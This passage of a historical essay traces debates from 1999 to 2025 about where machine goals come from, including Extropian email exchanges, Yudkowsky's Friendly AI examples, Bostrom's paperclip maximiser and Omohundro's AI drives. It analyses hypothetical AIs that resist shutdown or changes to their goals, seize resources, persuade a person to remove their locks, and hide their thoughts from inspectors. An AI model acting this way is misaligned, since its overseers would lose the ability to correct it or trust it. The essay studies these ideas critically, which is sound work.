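John Seely Brown, a researcher at Xerox, and Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They thought he had looked at where technology was heading and ignored the governments, courts, companies and protest movements that would change its direction. They gave the example of R. M. Langer, a physicist who in 1940 predicted typewriter-sized uranium power plants that would run people's cars. As late as 1974, some experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but politics, cost and public opposition kept the number to about 100.

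Their more recent example is genetically modified food, which in the late 1990s seemed unstoppable to both supporters and opponents. Within a few years, European regulators had put up barriers, Indian protesters had attacked seed companies, and American grain dealers were turning away loads that might contain a modified corn called StarLink. The company behind StarLink had earned less than $1 million from licensing it and was spending hundreds of millions of dollars to deal with the consequences.

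This is good evidence that societies can stop a profitable technology, but Europeans could refuse modified food because they had plenty of other food and did not yet depend on it. In Kaczynski's machine case, people may never reach a moment like the StarLink affair, because each new handover brings better results and nobody has a reason to protest. By the time something goes wrong, the alternatives may be gone. Brown and Duguid say that delay and hesitation can be useful when speed is part of the problem. That seems right, and delay may be most useful for keeping the alternatives in working order.

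Brown and Duguid also doubted that machines would take over human decisions. They thought that software agents were good at gathering and sorting data but often inept at tasks that call for judgement, taste or discretion, so they would complement people rather than compete with them. They also thought that robots could not learn in any significant way. At a conference in 2000, experts on humanlike robots rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace human beings at zero on a scale from zero to five. This was a reasonable description of the machines of the day, but a poor basis for a forecast. Programs now write essays and computer code, and people ask them for advice on matters of judgement. Any reply to Kaczynski that relies on machines being unable to do the work therefore gets weaker as they become able to do more of it.

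Brown and Duguid are more persuasive on replication. The economist Thomas Malthus expected population to outrun food, and by their account his reasoning implied a population 256 times larger by 2000, with only nine times as much food. Population grew about sixfold, and food production kept up. They argue from this that nothing replicates in isolation. A machine that copies itself needs materials, energy and suitable surroundings, and people can often change the surroundings. Computer users, for example, can disconnect from a network or "simply shut down".

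Kaczynski's third premise is that people can't turn the machines off, at least not without consequences no one would accept. In a footnote, Brown and Duguid concede that economically advanced societies "have become remarkably dependent" on fragile computer networks, but they set this aside because a threat to the networks is not a threat to the existence of humanity. That is a fair answer to Joy, whose subject was extinction, but it doesn't address the scenario in which humanity survives and machines make the decisions.

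They end by calling for new institutions, modelled on the many associations and laws that Americans created in response to industrialisation in the early twentieth century, but do not say what the new ones should be. They also hope that Joy's warning will prove false because people heed it. That may happen, but the dispute is hard to settle because both sides could claim credit if nothing terrible happened.

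### Lanier on treating software as a person

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, blamed technologists' view of people. In *One Half a Manifesto*, an essay published by the website Edge in September 2000, he attacked a set of beliefs he called "cybernetic totalism", including that patterns of information are the best way to understand reality and that people are nothing more than such patterns. He thought the ideology had spread so far because many of the people who build powerful technologies believe in it.

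Part of Lanier's answer to Joy is that software is bad and had not improved as quickly as hardware. He expected poor software to keep near-immortality expensive, and he thought that if near-immortality ever became cheap, the biological weapons in Joy's scenario would too. Joy partly agreed about software. He had written that it was so fragile that he never felt he was designing an intelligent machine. Lanier's argument has some force against the fear of runaway technology, but it doesn't answer the worry about dependence, because people can come to depend on software that makes bad decisions and then find it hard to stop.

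Lanier's warning about treating software as a person is more relevant to Handover. If a program seems as intelligent as the person using it, the program may have become cleverer, or the person may have lowered their standards to suit it. Kaczynski assumed that people would hand over decisions because the machines really did decide better. Lanier's warning suggests they might do so because they wrongly believe this, or because the program seems authoritative. Handover could then happen with much cruder machines than Kaczynski had in mind, and even if Better results were false. The mistake would also be easier to correct than real dependence, as long as somebody still remembered the program was a tool and could find out who had designed it.

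In his reply, *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil agreed with Lanier that subjective experience exists and is important. He added that it was not always clear whether Bill Joy's manifesto had another half, an enthusiasm for what technology could do. Kaczynski's argument depends little on whether machines could have experiences, since an official can defer to a computer that is not conscious.

### The Pew survey

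*The Future of the Internet II* (Anderson and Rainie, 2006) reported a 2006 survey of several hundred people who worked with or studied the internet, run by the Pew Internet & American Life Project with Elon University. Respondents agreed or disagreed with seven scenarios for 2020. In one, which is close to Kaczynski's machine case, software agents and automated control cut people out of activities such as surveillance, security and tracking. The technology then creates dangers and dependencies "that will not be recognized until it is impossible to reverse them". This is Handover followed by No return, and the scenario does not mention machines with goals of their own.

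Of the 742 respondents, 42% agreed, 54% disagreed and 4% gave no answer. That is roughly 310 people against 400.

The organisers collected answers online between 30 November 2005 and 4 April 2006. According to Pew Research Center, they first emailed 550 selected internet leaders, both enthusiasts and sceptics. They also asked the heads of bodies such as the Internet Society and the World Wide Web Consortium to pass the invitation to their members, and encouraged invitees to forward it to colleagues. Respondents entered an identification number, but the opening page supplied one for anyone who had not received it. More than half of respondents had been online before 1993, and about a quarter lived outside North America. Pew lists 19% as research scientists, 12% as entrepreneurs or business leaders and 9% as futurists or consultants.

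A sample like this can't show what share of internet experts held a view. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation or how those who ignored it differed from those who answered, and Anderson and Rainie warn that the results apply only to the people who took part. Pew Research Center reports that many engineers and computer scientists disagreed with the scenario, while many sociologists, government workers and policy makers thought parts of it deserved serious discussion. The majority might have gone the other way if more sociologists had forwarded the email.

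The wording also makes disagreement hard to interpret. Someone could disagree with the scenario because people would stay involved, because the damage would be reversible, or because it would not happen until 2050. Elon University's *The 2006 Survey* (2006) includes anonymous answers of all three kinds. Yet the university announced in a news release that 54% of respondents thought autonomous technology would not move beyond human control by 2020 "and it does not raise concern". Respondents could disagree with the scenario and still be concerned. One disagreed because some people already saw the loss of human skills as a problem.

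The survey is more useful as a collection of arguments, and Elon University called the written answers its most valuable result. Many of those who disagreed believed people could always turn the machines off. Fred Baker, chairman of the Internet Society's board, wrote that a computer would never be completely out of control until it could stop people from pulling its plug. This addresses the risk of a machine resisting shutdown, but not the risk of a society becoming too dependent on it to shut it down. Pekka Nikander of Ericsson came closer to addressing that second risk. He thought any technical change was reversible while people controlled the police and other armed power, but added that the reversal might take the form of a socioeconomic collapse, which is compatible with Kaczynski's argument.

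Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that automating telephone operators' work had not led to dangers and dependencies. But operators connected calls and did not decide who could make them. An anonymous respondent had a better reason for optimism, which was that they expected suppliers to compete by offering systems customers could control. If suppliers did, people could replace a bad system with another.

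On the other side, the most common worry was complexity. Robert Shaw of the International Telecommunication Union wrote that the science of understanding dependencies was growing more slowly than the desire to install the technology. The writer Howard Rheingold said that sections of power grids failed because the grids were already too complex for anyone to control predictably at all times. Gwynne Kostin, who worked for the US Department of Homeland Security, recalled a proposal for a data standard to help with emergency deployments during Hurricane Katrina, when there was no electricity or internet access. These are good examples of dependence, but not of irreversible dependence, because engineers do restore the power.

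Leigh Estabrook, a professor at the University of Illinois, thought that people always have control but often choose to give it up. Her example was an airline agent who says that "the computer won't allow it", when people had chosen to program the computer that way. Lanier had warned about much the same thing. Another respondent mentioned people who could not get their names off a security watch list. A person on such a list may be unable to reverse the system even though society can.

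Respondents on both sides worried about the people in charge. One expected humanity to keep control of its technology but thought "a relatively closed oligarchy" might end up holding that control, which is Kaczynski's elite case. The matter remains unsettled after 2020 because the scenario concerns dependencies that nobody notices until it is too late.

Few of the published answers discuss what goals machines might have. The forecaster Paul Saffo feared that some time after 2020 machines would become intelligent, evolve rapidly and treat people as pets. Simon Woodside, who ran a software company, thought that autonomous systems would be only tools, and so not a serious problem, until they became conscious. But watch lists were only tools, and they were already causing serious problems for people listed by mistake.

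## Would machines come to want things? The futurist and transhumanist dispute, 1999 to 2003

Some years before the Pew survey, a small group of futurists and transhumanists argued at length, mostly by email, about where a machine's goals would come from. Some expected machines to develop purposes as they became more complex or more intelligent. Others replied that a machine would have only the purposes that something had given it, but they came to think that this was still cause for concern.

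### Writers who expected purposes to appear

*What is the Singularity?* (Smart, 2001) places the singularity 20 to 140 years away and treats it as the latest stage of a very old process. Smart says information processing has moved from atoms to genes, then to nervous systems, shared ideas and finally technology, with each stage needing less space, matter, energy and time for a given computation. Digital computers had already gone through five kinds of hardware, from mechanical parts to integrated circuits. Smart expects information processing to move to another material when the current one reaches its limits. People who remain merely biological would then be unable to understand a world driven by computers.

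Smart doesn't claim that machines will have goals, though he makes it sound as if they do when he writes that information processing systems have always "discovered ever-more-clever ways to rearrange themselves". Such a trend doesn't require the systems to want anything. Transistors replaced vacuum tubes because engineers wanted smaller and more reliable parts and customers paid for them. If Smart is right, people may lose control of a society too complex for them, which was one of Kaczynski's premises, but we still wouldn't know what the machines would pursue.

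Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, thought that people and the networks connecting them were becoming parts of a single "global brain". Its goals would therefore come at least partly from people, much as a company's goals come from its owners, staff and customers. Such a system can still do things that none of its members want, as markets sometimes do.

Ben Goertzel, chief technology officer of the company Webmind, had a more definite view. Brian Atkins (2000), in *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, forwarded an email in which Goertzel quoted from his forthcoming book. Goertzel expected the internet to fill with communities of programs, called Webminds, that would be "autonomous, self-directed systems, concerned with achieving their own goals and their own happiness". He worried less about these programs than about evil people using AI. He thought Webminds would have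 no built-in urge for aggression because they would not grow up among predators and prey, and that their "fitness" would depend on being useful to people.

The book extract is less reassuring than the email. Goertzel wrote that programmers could make a Webmind compassionate by having its happiness rise when it sensed that the others it dealt with were happy. Simulations at his company suggested that compassion would make a community work better. But a single selfish Webmind in a compassionate community would have an advantage. Others would notice and introduce more selfish ones, until the compassionate society dissolved. He thought a central authority could not prevent this, because nobody owns the internet. The compassionate Webminds would have to refuse to deal with selfish ones, even if this hurt them in the short term. Selfish Webminds would then learn to appear compassionate, and some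 compassionate ones would be mistaken for selfish ones.

Goertzel thus gives machine goals two sources, the definition of happiness that designers build in and selection among the programs. He even expected selection to produce something like a parental instinct, because Webminds that took good care of their "babies" would have more successful ones. This second source undermines his reassurance, because usefulness to people decides which programs spread only while people do the choosing. In Goertzel's society, Webminds also pay one another for answers, choose partners to reproduce with and shun misfits, so the traits that spread would increasingly be those that other Webminds reward. Moravec had to strand companies in space to remove people from the selection, but Goertzel's Webminds could largely do without human selection while running on ordinary servers.

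Hugo de Garis, who was trying to build artificial brains from neural networks that he evolved instead of designing by hand, predicted godlike machines he called "artilects" and a terrible war over whether to build them. He thought the machines would be too complex for anyone to predict and might come to regard people as pests. Unpredictability is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't explain where a machine's goals would come from. De Garis's method suggests they could come from selection, since an evolved network tends to do whatever its breeder or surroundings selected it for.

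### The Extropians argue by email

Much of the dispute took place on the Extropians' mailing list. Goertzel (2000), in *The Extropian Creed*, described the Extropians as a group of transhumanist futurists, centred in California, who wanted to develop every kind of technology as fast as possible. Two of the most active participants were Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who would soon work for the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit set up to build AI.

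In February 1999, the list discussed whether people could fix the motivations of a mind that was able to rewrite itself. Billy Brown, a member, asked how anyone would make sure that an AI did not violate its moral directives. Bostrom (1999), in *RE: Posthuman mind control*, was pleased that they had narrowed the dispute down to "an implementation issue". He thought designers could easily avoid unintended consequences by giving a superintelligence the desire to interpret its values as its creators had meant them. Brown replied that he had less powerful machines in mind, and that a set of moral principles does not determine what such a machine will decide to do. Bostrom's suggestion is a good one, but it does not remove the difficulty, because the creators would still have to build in that desire correctly.

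In *Re: Posthuman mind control*, Yudkowsky (1999) rejected an assumption that Bostrom and Brown shared, and said he could write an AI that worked without any initial goals. He argued that a mind's choices follow from its knowledge and reasoning, so they change as it becomes more intelligent. He called a perfectly constant set of goals a "chimera" and thought superintelligences probably would not have goal systems at all. Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour means smart, purposeful action.

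I think most readers will side with Bostrom here. A chess program might identify which moves lead to checkmate, but this alone wouldn't lead it to play them unless something in the program favoured winning. Yudkowsky soon changed his mind, and by 2001 he was writing that any real-world AI would choose its actions based on goals.

Bostrom also argued that a rational agent would not deliberately change its most fundamental values, because it would have to judge the change by those same values. Yudkowsky objected that people do this every time they change religion. Bostrom replied that somebody who stops believing in healing crystals has corrected a factual mistake, not changed a value. Yudkowsky asked whether "fundamental" then meant anything more than "whatever doesn't change".

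That is a fair question, but Bostrom could answer that a final goal is one the agent would keep pursuing even after learning that it helped with nothing else. The believer in crystals wanted to be healthy, and still does. Bostrom's argument has a more serious gap. He conceded that fundamental values can change without any rational choice, as they may at puberty, and a mind that edits its own code could change its values by mistake. His argument therefore shows that such a mind would have a reason to keep its goals, but not that it would succeed.

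The list returned to the subject in October 1999. Gingell (1999), in *Re: technophobes*, pointed out that evolution produced the human sex drive and survival instinct, that neither is essential to intelligence, and that an engineered brain might have nothing like them. But he agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody could hard-wire high-level motivations. Robert Bradbury (1999), in *AI motivations & Self-rewiring*, thought this depended on how people built the machine. He said he could program or evolve a junk email filter that would have no motivation to dominate him. He worried about intelligence that developed from the bottom up without constraints. He wanted designers to build in, at a fundamental level, a rule that an AI must get approval from other sentient beings before modifying its goals, and he wanted any attempt to do so without approval to feel to the AI like holding a hand in a fire.

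Someone replied to Bradbury that a junk-mail filter was the wrong example, because the question was about systems that could learn completely new skills and behave in ways their designers had not anticipated. Bradbury's own story about unconstrained AI shows another problem with his rule. In the story, the program goes to a chat room and persuades an unsuspecting person to download software that removes its locks. A program that can do that can probably also persuade somebody to approve a change to its goals.

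### Does every goal require survival?

A member who signed himself D. den Otter thought that the details of a machine's goals would hardly matter. His argument, pieced together from an exchange in March 2000, goes like this:

1. (Survival) Whatever else a machine is trying to do, it has to survive to do it.
2. (Rivals) People could copy their minds into computers and become as powerful as the machine, so every person is a potential rival.
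3. (Control) The more a machine controls its surroundings, the better its chances of surviving.

A fully rational machine would therefore take control of everything, whatever its final goal.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, replied that needing to survive does not imply taking all the resources. If one of the machine's goals is to let every human be all they can be, monopolising resources gets in the way, and destroying humans makes no sense. Den Otter (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, insisted that it does, for a mind that "doesn't like loose ends". He also asked where the benevolent goal would come from. He thought survival was a logical goal, but caring about humans would be a random preference, like having a favourite colour.

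Den Otter is right that survival helps with almost any goal, but his conclusion requires survival to be worth sacrificing anything for. A machine that wants to survive so that it can help people has no reason to protect itself by killing them. His complaint about random preferences also undermines his own argument. In the same message he calls survival "a super-subgoal rather than a supergoal", says that survival for its own sake is rather pointless, and concludes that it all comes down to arbitrary choices. If every final goal is arbitrary, a benevolent one is no more arbitrary than the rest, so designers might as well choose it.

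A narrower but still alarming version of the argument holds up. A machine whose final goal has nothing to do with people has no reason to give up anything for their safety, and it may have a reason to take what they need. From 2007, Steve Omohundro developed similar reasoning into a general theory.

Den Otter had another objection, which Yudkowsky did not address in his reply. Yudkowsky wanted to build a "Sysop", a benevolent superintelligence that would let people do as they liked except harm one another, and would always be more intelligent than any of them. Den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop, since a simple glitch could change its goals. People living under a Sysop could not correct or stop it, so they would have lost control even if everything went well.

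### Why would an AI be friendly?

In September 2000 a member with the pseudonym Zero Powers asked the list why an AI would want to be friendly. He imagined himself in its place and thought he would feel exploited by lesser beings with their "puny, little problems". Vinge had similarly asked his readers to imagine themselves as the AI, locked in a house. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, answered that Zero Powers would feel this way because he was a human, with evolved machinery for detecting cheats and avoiding exploitation. Yudkowsky added that if all final goals are arbitrary, a superintelligence should do what we ask "for lack of anything better to do".

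The first half of this argument is also a strong reply to Vinge, but the second half doesn't follow, because a machine with nothing better to do still has no reason to do what we ask unless somebody has built it to respond to requests. Emlyn O'Regan raised a different doubt, that the machine might think about a request and do something the person asking had never considered.

The programmer Hal Finney, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted, argued that the idea of a system choosing its own goals seems contradictory. To choose, a system must rank the options, and a ranking already implies a goal. Choosing your own goals would be like proving your own axioms. This is a good argument that a machine couldn't look over the possible purposes and pick one without already having a goal. But it doesn't apply when a machine acquires a goal without choosing it, which can happen if its designers specify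 the wrong goal, if it learns the wrong one in training, or if selection favours variants that have a certain goal.

Zero Powers kept pressing. Once the AI was as intelligent as a human, wouldn't it ask who it was, and whether it was fair that ignorant humans gave it orders? A poster called xgl replied that self-interest is an evolved adaptation and fairness mostly a human concept. Yudkowsky said that asking these questions would do no harm if they have no answers, and that if there is an objective morality, the AI would throw out its initial goals anyway. In 2000 he still allowed that a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover what is right and abandon its programmers' goals, so he could not promise that built-in friendliness would last.

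Another member, Jon Reeves, asked instead why an AI would want to be unfriendly, since exterminating several billion people would take a lot of time and energy. Yudkowsky agreed that it would have no motive to exterminate anyone. He said the possibility under discussion was that the machine would see no particular difference between humans and other pieces of matter, and would use us "for spare parts". If it was friendly, he said, that would be because its programmers had made it so.

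Eugene Leitl had a similar fear for a different reason. Leitl (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, expected superintelligences to wipe out all biological life, including people, almost instantly and "as a side effect of them going about their business". In a later message he described rogue programs on the network competing with one another while people tried to shut them down, until the best of them removed every threat as a precaution. Samantha Atkins couldn't see why they would bother, since people would soon be unable to kill such advanced programs. But Leitl was worried about the period before that, when people could still threaten them.

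Yudkowsky asked Leitl which final goal would make it useful for an AI to spread and diversify. That is the right question about a machine someone has designed, but not about a population of evolving programs, because selection can favour programs that spread even if spreading serves none of their goals. Leitl seems to have seen the difference. He said he was not worried as long as Yudkowsky's project did not borrow ideas from biology or use evolutionary algorithms. Brian Atkins, who directed the Singularity Institute, said it had no plans to use such algorithms.

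### Selfishness and retaliation in *Creating Friendly AI*

Yudkowsky (2001) turned these emails into a book-length argument, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which the Singularity Institute published that June. He used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that makes real plans in the world and whose actions benefit people without harming them. He called final goals "supergoals" and instrumental goals "subgoals", and thought that many mistakes in speculation about AI came from confusing the two.

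In the kind of goal system he describes, value flows backwards from ends to means. Suppose that achieving A is worth 23.75 to a machine and failing to achieve it is worth 8.94. Achieving A is then worth 14.81 more than failing. If some event E has an 83% chance of leading to A, its value is

0.83 × 14.81 = 12.29

If the advantage of A later falls to 10.06, the value of E falls to 8.35. The machine values E only because of A, so E stops mattering if A does.

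Yudkowsky used retaliation to show how much people project human reactions onto machines. A person who is punched in the nose feels their blood race, clenches their fists, and has to restrain the urge to hit back. A young AI has none of the mechanisms behind these reactions. It might conclude that it should not stand there next time. If it knew a little more about people, it might ask whether the punch was necessary for some reason, and whether it should punch itself in the nose every so often.

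To invent retaliation from nothing, the AI would first have to work out that the person meant to hit it and to cause damage. It would also need the idea of an opponent, someone who wants a thing to fail because you want it to succeed, which it might get from playing chess. It would then have to notice that the attacker was something like an opponent. Finally, it would have to understand that people are less likely to hit someone who hits back. Even then, it might reasonably decide not to retaliate, since a crowd that saw a machine punch a human would probably want to destroy the machine.

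Yudkowsky accepts the objection that an AI could learn from people that people hit back. He expects an AI to have read much of the internet, including thousands or millions of hints about human retaliation. In a footnote, he says that a fairly stupid AI might take the answer "punch back" from human literature, or might burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it any more. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so the footnote describes them better than the blank slate in his main text does. But an AI can copy how people respond to being hit without having their reasons for responding that way.

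Yudkowsky says he often had to answer a second objection, that an AI which learns retaliation is sometimes useful will rewrite itself to retaliate automatically, and so end up with a new final goal. He argues that it won't. Neurons fire about 200 times a second, so a human in a fight has no time to work out from first principles whether to hit back, and an instinct is useful. A processor running two billion steps a second can repeat the reasoning each time in almost no time. Turning retaliation into an instinct might save the AI a millisecond, but it would then retaliate even when doing so works against its present goals. Judged by those goals, the harm would far outweigh the time saved.

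This is a good argument about a machine that understands its own goals and decides how to edit itself. It matters for the whole dispute because it shows that a machine won't necessarily come to want survival for its own sake just because survival is useful. But a machine that picks up habits through training doesn't decide whether to adopt them. If training rewards retaliation often enough, the machine may end up retaliating whether or not this serves any further goal.

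Yudkowsky treats selfishness the same way, defining it as any system of goals centred on the one who has them, including a decent person's concern for their own life. Evolution acts mainly on individuals, so it built human instincts around the individual. An AI without that history, he argues, would have no selfishness to suppress. It would value its own working parts only as a person values a useful computer. He describes a self-centred goal system as "something that's added to a mind, not something that's taken away". Eric Drexler revived the evolutionary point in 2025, in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*.

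Yudkowsky did not plan to build AI by evolution, but he argued that even this method need not produce selfishness. Breeders could give each variant a set of problems and keep the variants that solved them best. An AI that already tried hard to solve the problems because doing so helped people would gain nothing from also being selfish. If the breeders let its goals mutate too, he expected them to end up with an AI whose final goal was to solve whatever problem it was given.

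Yudkowsky offers this as a reason not to expect selfish machines, and it is a fair one, but the machine he describes still has a goal that nobody assigned. The breeders wanted an AI that solved problems in order to help people, and they got one that treats solving problems as an end in itself. It would not be selfish, but it might do appalling things to solve a problem. He also thought that evolving populations of AIs that interact socially, as in Goertzel's picture, would make friendliness much harder to achieve.

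### The traffic controller

Yudkowsky's most useful example is an AI that people are training to control traffic across a city. It treats congestion as bad and people getting places on time as good. To reduce congestion, it has to model congestion well, which requires efficient ways of thinking about traffic and at least 512 GB of memory. It therefore has an instrumental goal of keeping 512 GB of memory.

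Now someone who hates technology removes a gigabyte of the traffic AI's memory. This is the closest equivalent to punching it in the nose. The AI's goal is to reduce congestion, which requires modelling traffic, which requires enough memory, so it has a reason to get the gigabyte back. But it has no particular reason to think the intruder meant to attack *it*, rather than the memory chips or the city's traffic.

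The memory matters to the controller only for the sake of the traffic, so if its programmers found a method that needed only 256 GB, it would have no reason to object to losing the other half. Yudkowsky says that it would regard the programmers' work on its code as desirable, because the work improves its modelling. For the same reason, it should accept being replaced by a better controller. But it would have a reason to resist being switched off at rush hour with nothing to take its place, since the roads would jam. A creature that valued its own existence would resist being replaced as well as being switched off, whereas the controller would resist only when the traffic would suffer.

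People can predict what this controller will defend and why, which looks reassuring. But in a footnote Yudkowsky considers a controller that treats congestion as bad in itself, rather than because people want to get to places. Such a controller might start running over pedestrians to increase speeds. It would be an ordinary traffic controller "to whom it has never occurred that running over pedestrians is bad", not a fanatic who thought traffic more important than pedestrians.

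The goal system explains how this happens. Suppose the controller compares two plans for a busy junction, one that stops the cars while people cross and one that doesn't. If only delay to vehicles counts, the second plan scores better, and an injured pedestrian affects the score only if the body slows the cars down. The controller is reasoning correctly, using the goal its programmers gave it.

Yudkowsky's remedy is to make smooth traffic an instrumental goal, pursued only because it helps people. He points out that an action can serve an instrumental goal without serving the final one. Faster traffic normally helps people, and driving through pedestrians may make traffic faster, but driving through pedestrians doesn't help people. A controller that checks each plan against its final goal would give this plan no value in the first place, so programmers wouldn't have to write separate rules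 about pedestrians, cyclists and children chasing footballs. The remedy does require the programmers to get the final goal right, and the controller to understand what helping people involves.

This example shifts the danger from rebellion to what the designers leave out. Writers who feared rebellion assumed that a machine would resent its position, as a slave might, and would turn on its masters when it became strong enough. Yudkowsky thought this absurd, because resentment of low status evolved in creatures who lived in tribes. But by the same reasoning, a machine would lack evolved decency as well as evolved selfishness. A human traffic officer who was told to speed up the cars would never think of running people over, so the instructions don't need to forbid it. A machine may lack any such concern that its designers fail to specify.

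Wiener had made part of this case with his factory full of unsaleable bottles. Yudkowsky added an account of why people keep worrying about the wrong thing, and a structure that shows where the mistake enters. He was also more hopeful. He mentioned an AI that kills everyone by converting the solar system into computing hardware to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. He said that everyone who hears the story knows this is unfriendly, so an AI that fully understood how people make such judgements might need no clumsy safeguards. Yudkowsky knew that an AI could understand what people would object to without caring about it, and he thought the distinctive problem was to build an AI that *wants* to learn what is friendly.

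### When a machine defends the goal it was given

The controller would welcome its programmers' improvements to its code, but it might not welcome an attempt to change its final goal. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short article from the Singularity Institute, gives the example of an AI in a car factory whose absolute final goal is to paint cars green. The factory then decides that it wants red cars. The AI predicts that if it lets people change its goal, it will paint cars red and fewer cars will be green. That outcome is bad by its present goal, so it resists the change. An infant AI would be unlikely to succeed, but a more capable one might.

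The AI defends a goal that people assigned to it, for the reason Bostrom gave in 1999 for expecting a rational agent to keep its fundamental values. This requires no evolved instinct and no concern for itself. Bostrom's reason is comforting if the goal is good, but it also explains why people may be unable to correct a flawed one. This supplies what the original argument needed at No return, without relying on Own goals. It also weakens the case of den Otter's opponents a little, because even a machine with a harmless-sounding goal has a reason to fight its owners.

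The article proposes that designers make the AI uncertain about its goals. If the AI treats "paint cars green" as its best guess at what people want, and knows that the guess came from the programmers, a programmer who says "red" has given it better information. The AI should accept this correction as it would one about the colour of the sky. But designers must build in the uncertainty early, because an AI that regards its goal as correct by definition will also resist any attempt to make it uncertain.

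This clever proposal answers the case of the cars, but it works less well as the AI grows confident. An AI that thinks it already knows what people want may treat a programmer's correction as a mistake. In his book, Yudkowsky did not always consider this a fault, since he wanted an ideal AI to do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. But such an AI could also overrule programmers who were right. According to the article, making an AI friendly would nevertheless take little effort compared with building AI at all. *Creating Friendly AI* makes the same claim, according to the Alignment Forum's summary.

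By 2004 Yudkowsky had revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) also wrote that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name for such a system than "AI". The longer name makes it harder to imagine the system as a resentful person.

### Bostrom on flawed goals, and the transhumanist FAQ

Bostrom brought these ideas to academic readers. His 2002 paper listed a badly programmed superintelligence among existential risks, meaning risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Its creators might mistakenly give it goals that lead it to destroy humankind, for example by making an instrumental goal a final one. In Bostrom's illustration, a machine asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked.

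Yudkowsky had argued that an AI would not make this mistake when editing itself, because its current goals would give it a reason not to. Bostrom points out that people can make the mistake when they choose the AI's goals. Yudkowsky's murderous traffic controller is an example, since reducing congestion should only have been a means to an end.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) separated intelligence from motive more explicitly. He wrote that humans are rarely willing slaves, but that a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its final goal and feel no desire to free itself. It could equally have a goal as arbitrary as making paperclips, and resist any attempt to change that goal. If well-meaning programmers gave it that goal by mistake, it might turn the Earth, and then growing parts of space, into paperclip factories.

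The paperclip machine differs from the machines that Vinge and Warwick feared. It doesn't want freedom, and it would try to survive only so that it could make paperclips. Whether it has a goal of its own depends partly on what we mean by the phrase. Its programmers wrote the goal down, but they never intended the machine to pursue it this far. The example shows that a superintelligence *could* have a ruinous goal, but not how likely programmers are to give it one. Nobody would set out to build a superintelligence just to make paperclips.

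Bostrom also argued that a superintelligence that started out friendly would not deliberately make itself unfriendly, because a friend does not want to become someone who will hurt you. He concluded that its makers should give it friendliness as its top goal. This repeats his 1999 argument and leaves the same gap, since the machine could still change by accident.

The Transhumanist FAQ, which Bostrom revised in 2003, gave similar advice to a wider audience. It said that a superintelligence should have a clear goal structure with friendliness to humans at the top, and that its builders should have to make a strong case for its safety before running it. To make that case, they would need some way to check the machine's actual goals. Yudkowsky had already advised designers to assume that they could not rely on inspecting an AI's thoughts, because an unfriendly AI would probably succeed in hiding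 them if it tried.

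## Goals that serve other goals, 2007 to 2025

Yudkowsky's traffic controller guards its memory only because the memory helps it reduce congestion. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost every advanced AI would reason this way, whatever goal its designers gave it, and that the results would often be dangerous. In his view, a machine can derive needs from its goal without having to evolve or become conscious.

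### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that advanced systems will have "unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal. He says he doesn't care what the goal is, or whether engineers build the system from neural networks or theorem provers. His usual example is a chess-playing robot.

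Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, notes that words like "wants" can be metaphors without harming the argument, as long as the machine acts as if it had the goals and fears they describe. This applies to talk of what a chess robot "wants", though it may sound like the personification that Durant found in Warwick.

Omohundro begins with self-improvement. If the robot finds a faster way to search for moves, it will play better in every later game, so a single change can help it for the rest of its existence. He doubts that barriers would stop it. If engineers made the robot averse to editing its own code, it might build a second program to run the improved calculations. This argument assumes that the robot understands its own workings, expects a long future in which to benefit, and stands to gain more than it risks. The last assumption is doubtful because, as Omohundro himself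 says, a change that subtly altered the robot's goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, forever. He concludes that the robot would study itself carefully before changing anything. But it might equally decide to leave itself alone, and Salib's title rejects the drive outright.

Omohundro next argues that a self-improving machine would write its goals down as a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number according to how desirable it is. The machine would then choose the action with the highest expected utility:

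expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its utility)

Omohundro relies on a theorem from economics, which implies that an agent can waste resources by its own standards unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles, using up petrol and ending up where they started. Rivals in a market or in nature exploit only the inconsistencies they have found, but Omohundro expects a machine that examines itself to look for all of them.

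This argument assumes that removing an inconsistency is worth the trouble. Bostrom pointed out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent that never meets a crafty bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs. An agent can also act as if it had a utility function without writing one down, just as most people avoid driving in circles between cities without assigning each city a number.

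According to Omohundro, a machine that has a utility function will try to protect it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) says the chess robot would resist an attempt to make it value checkers too, just as the AI in the car factory resisted red paint. Omohundro allows some exceptions. A machine short of storage might delete a part of its utility function that it never expects to use. A machine in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its opponents to deter them. A defeated machine might accept new goals to avoid being destroyed.

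The assumption behind this drive is that the machine judges the future by its present goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. In an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a reader replied that people will probably build AIs with preferences roughly like this:

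E[ Σₜ V₀(sₜ) ]

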